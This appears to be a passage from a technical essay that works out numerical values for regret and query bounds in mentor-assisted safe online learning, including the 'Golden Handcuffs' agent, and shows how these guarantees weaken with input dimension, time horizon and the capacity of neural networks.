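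Some of this weakness comes from the proof. A designer can make the agent more careful by lowering ε, which sets both the query rate and the familiarity distance. At the lowest value the theorem allows, ε = 1/T, the agent asks the mentor in every round and has no regret, but the formula still gives 2.7 for ten dimensions and a billion rounds. No other choice of ε makes the bound informative at that size either.

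Including the hidden constants, which are given in the proof, raises the one-dimensional figure only from 0.02 to 0.037. Concentrated inputs have a larger effect. With σ = 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.24, which guarantees 79% of the mentor's chance. The published formula would give 2.1, because it multiplies d by 1/σ, while the proof adds one term for d and another for 1/σ.

The later theorem by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues keeps these terms separate and reduces the number of queries. The share of rounds with a query shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which after a billion rounds is 0.6% in one dimension and 39% in ten. For environments with irreversible actions, the bound on the average reward lost per round is this share times (log T + 1), which is 21.7 for a billion rounds. The bound is then 0.12 in one dimension, 0.69 in two and 1.6 in three. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, it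 guarantees nothing after a billion rounds in three or more dimensions.

Hedge's bound doesn't depend on the input's dimension. With 1,000 rules and a billion rounds, it allows excess mistakes in at most 0.006% of rounds, but it doesn't limit how harmful each mistake is.

### Covering the space with examples

The mentor bounds depend on dimension because the agent needs a nearby example before it can act alone. On a line of length 1, about ten examples are enough to have one within 0.1 of every point. A square takes about 100, and a ten-dimensional cube takes about 10^10, which is ten times the number of rounds in our example.

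Plaut and colleagues bound the number of queries about unfamiliar inputs by counting how many separate examples fit into the space, which gives a limit of order D^n/ε. In ten dimensions, 1/ε is about 370 million, so these queries could take up 37% of a billion rounds even if D were 1. But a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √10, so D^n is 100,000. The proof's constant, which includes a factor of 3^n, adds another factor of about 1,100 for each action. The limit is then far above a billion, so the theorem allows the agent to ask in every round.

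Measuring the inputs in larger units doesn't solve this. If we halve all distances, D^n falls by a factor of 1,024 and the agent asks less. But the regret bound doubles, because L doubles when the same change in risk happens over half the distance.

A better remedy would be a representation that describes each situation with a few numbers. An X-ray may have a million pixels, but perhaps only a spot's size, density and position matter. The representation would have to keep every feature that affects which actions are safe. If two situations get the same numbers, the distance between them is zero, so local generalization requires the mentor's action in one to be exactly as safe in the other.

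Nearby points must also have similar risks, so L has to stay moderate. We could turn ten numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but two combined numbers only 10^(−10) apart could come from sets of ten that differ by almost 0.1 in every number. L would then have to be a billion or more, which would bring the difficulty back.

Finally, the mentor's decisions must follow a rule that depends only on these few numbers and belongs to a learnable class. If the radiologist considers the patient's age but the representation omits it, cases with the same numbers will sometimes get different answers. The smoothed-adversary version of the theorem also requires the inputs to remain spread out.

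The agent might benefit from simple structure in its inputs even if nobody specifies that structure, because the counting argument concerns only inputs that actually occur. If all the million-pixel images lay close to a four-dimensional surface, the number of examples that could lie a distance r apart would grow roughly like (D/r)^4. The theorem's rates depend on the full dimension n, so someone would have to rework it to use this. Even with four dimensions, it would guarantee only 13% of the mentor's chance after a billion rounds.

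### What the Golden Handcuffs cost

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't measure distances, so the number of input dimensions doesn't appear in its bounds. They depend instead on how far ahead it plans and how large a penalty −L it guards against (this L is unrelated to local generalization).

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. At step one billion, the random trigger fires with probability (10^9)^(−1/3) = 0.001 and gives a mentor control for 20.7/(6 × 0.01) = 345 steps. On average, the mentor takes 345 steps for every 1,000 the agent takes, or 26% of the total (345/1,345). This share doesn't fall to 1% until about 1.6 × 10^14 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the mentor would control 78% of steps at step one billion.

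Safety against complicated events requires a much larger L. To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause an event that takes 100 bits to recognize, L must be at least 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, even if the unknown constant C is zero. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, so a program that recognizes a real catastrophe would probably be much longer.

The regret bound limits the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T, and the bound is informative only if this term is below T. That requires T^(1/3) to exceed 6L², so T must exceed 216 · L^6. With L = 2^100, this is about 10^183 steps. Even L = 1,000, which covers events of at most about ten bits, requires about 2 × 10^20 steps.

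Part of the problem is the agent itself, so a tighter proof wouldn't fully solve it. A step can count as novel just because its number is easy to specify, so an L large enough to block every 100-bit event also makes a mentor act at every step whose number a program can recognize with 100 bits. Specifying t takes about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits plus a fixed overhead. Without the overhead, 100 bits are enough to specify any step up to about 10^26, and with 40 bits of overhead, any step up to about 5 × 10^14. Mentors choose every action during that time, so the agent is safe if they are.

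The same argument limits the protection that any version of the agent can offer early on. For steps up to one million, log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t is at most about 29. If we want the agent to take even one step by itself in that period, the theorem can guarantee protection only against events that take fewer than about 29 bits plus the overhead. A prior based on earlier experience might allow more, but the theorem assumes a prior that weights worlds by program length.

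Planning further ahead is also a problem because, under such a prior, confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore base their rates on predictions about the near future, which become reliable much sooner.

### Computing each decision

Unlike the Golden Handcuffs agent, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is computable, but each round takes at least as long as going through its whole list of policies. In one dimension with T = 10^9, ε is one in a million, so the list's maximum length of (41/ε)^d is 41 million policies for d = 1 and about 10^76 for d = 10. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this length, which is about 175 for d = 10. But a computer that checked 10^18 policies per second would need about 10^58 seconds to go through a list that long and make one decision.

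Theorists hope to avoid the list by using an optimization oracle, a routine that finds the rule in a class that best fits a given data set. Developers do roughly this when they train a network by gradient descent. Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that such a routine isn't enough to make online learning fast against an unrestricted adversary. Learning against smoothed adversaries is easier, but the earlier fast algorithms needed either samples from the underlying distribution or labels that some rule in the class predicts perfectly.

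Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, removed both requirements in October. In each round, their learner does the following:

1. It draws a random number from a bell curve for each past example and uses it to change how strongly that example favours one label over the other.
2. It calls the oracle once to find the rule that best fits the altered data.
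3. It uses that rule for the current prediction.

The noise keeps an adversary from predicting the learner's choice, as random selection does in Hedge.

The regret is at most of order d · log²(2T/σ) · √(T/σ), and the learner doesn't need to know T, σ or the underlying distribution. For d = σ = 1 and a billion rounds, this expression is about 15 million, or 1.5% of the rounds. With d = 10 and σ = 0.01, it exceeds the number of rounds, mainly because the squared logarithm is nearly 700.

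Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, independently analysed nearly the same algorithm when inputs are i.i.d. and an adversary chooses the losses. Ignoring logarithms, their bound grows like √(dT), while the bound for the best earlier method of this kind grows like T^(3/4). With d = 1 and a billion rounds, these come to about 32,000 and 5.6 million. However, the new bound also has a factor of log² T, about 430 here, which could cancel the gain.

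Such results may improve quickly. Voitovych and colleagues worked on a weaker T^(3/4) bound with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August. On 6 September, GPT-6 Astra proposed the algorithm that gave them a √T bound.

Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that methods like these could make their algorithm efficient, but the new bound is too weak to substitute directly. Even when some rule in the class is always right, the bound grows like √T, which is too fast for the proof about irreversible environments in two or more dimensions.

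Faster computation wouldn't remove the dependence on dimension either. Voitovych and colleagues also treat richer classes, such as all functions of n inputs that change at a limited rate, where their average regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), the same rate as in the later mentor theorem. In ten dimensions, that is 0.39 after a billion rounds. The best possible rate for i.i.d. data is T^(−1/10), which gives 0.13. Learning such functions in ten dimensions is slow even without an adversary or a risk of catastrophe.

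### The capacity of neural networks

So far d has been 1 or 10, but it is much larger if the policy class contains everything a modern network could compute. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers, the networks behind language models, at order WH · log(CW) for W parameters, H layers and a context of C tokens. A model with a billion parameters, 32 layers and a context of 100,000 tokens could have a VC dimension of about a trillion.

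The exact VC dimension of transformers is uncertain. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows like the fourth power of its measure of size and a lower bound that grows linearly. If that measure is 1,000, the bounds differ by a factor of a billion, ignoring constants.

The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for linear rules with exact real numbers, so it is infinite for any network that can represent them. Finite precision makes it finite, as it does for thresholds. A billion 16-bit parameters allow at most 2^(16 billion) different networks, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 16 billion, and the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

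With d = 16 billion, the mentor bound needs about 4 × 10^42 rounds to bring regret down to 0.01, even if inputs differ in only one dimension. Ordinary i.i.d. guarantees also require a very large number of examples. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that this number is of order d divided by the target error rate, which is 1.6 trillion for an error rate of 1%.

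These dimensions depend on every rule that a network could represent, including ones that training would never produce. More specific measures also depend on the data. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that every input is at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the boundaries at which the first layer's units switch. This stops an adversary from choosing midpoints ever closer to a boundary. For threshold rules on [0,1] with a margin of 0.001, a learner that guesses by halving would make at most about nine mistakes.

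For networks, the best possible mistake bound depends mainly on a packing number, which is the largest number of balls that fit into the input space so that flat cuts can separate them all. Each ball's radius is the margin. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a grid holds five balls of radius 0.1 along each side, or about 10 million in total. The paper concludes that a bound independent of dimension would need further restrictions on the network and its inputs.

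Developers could choose a much smaller class, since the mentor theorem requires only that the class contain the mentor's policy. They might freeze most of a trained network and let the agent choose among linear rules on ten of its features. The VC dimension would then be 11, and the theorem would apply to smoothed inputs if the mentor's decisions followed one of these rules. But if the agent also measured distance by those ten features, the regret bound for a billion rounds would be 11 × 7.7, or about 85.
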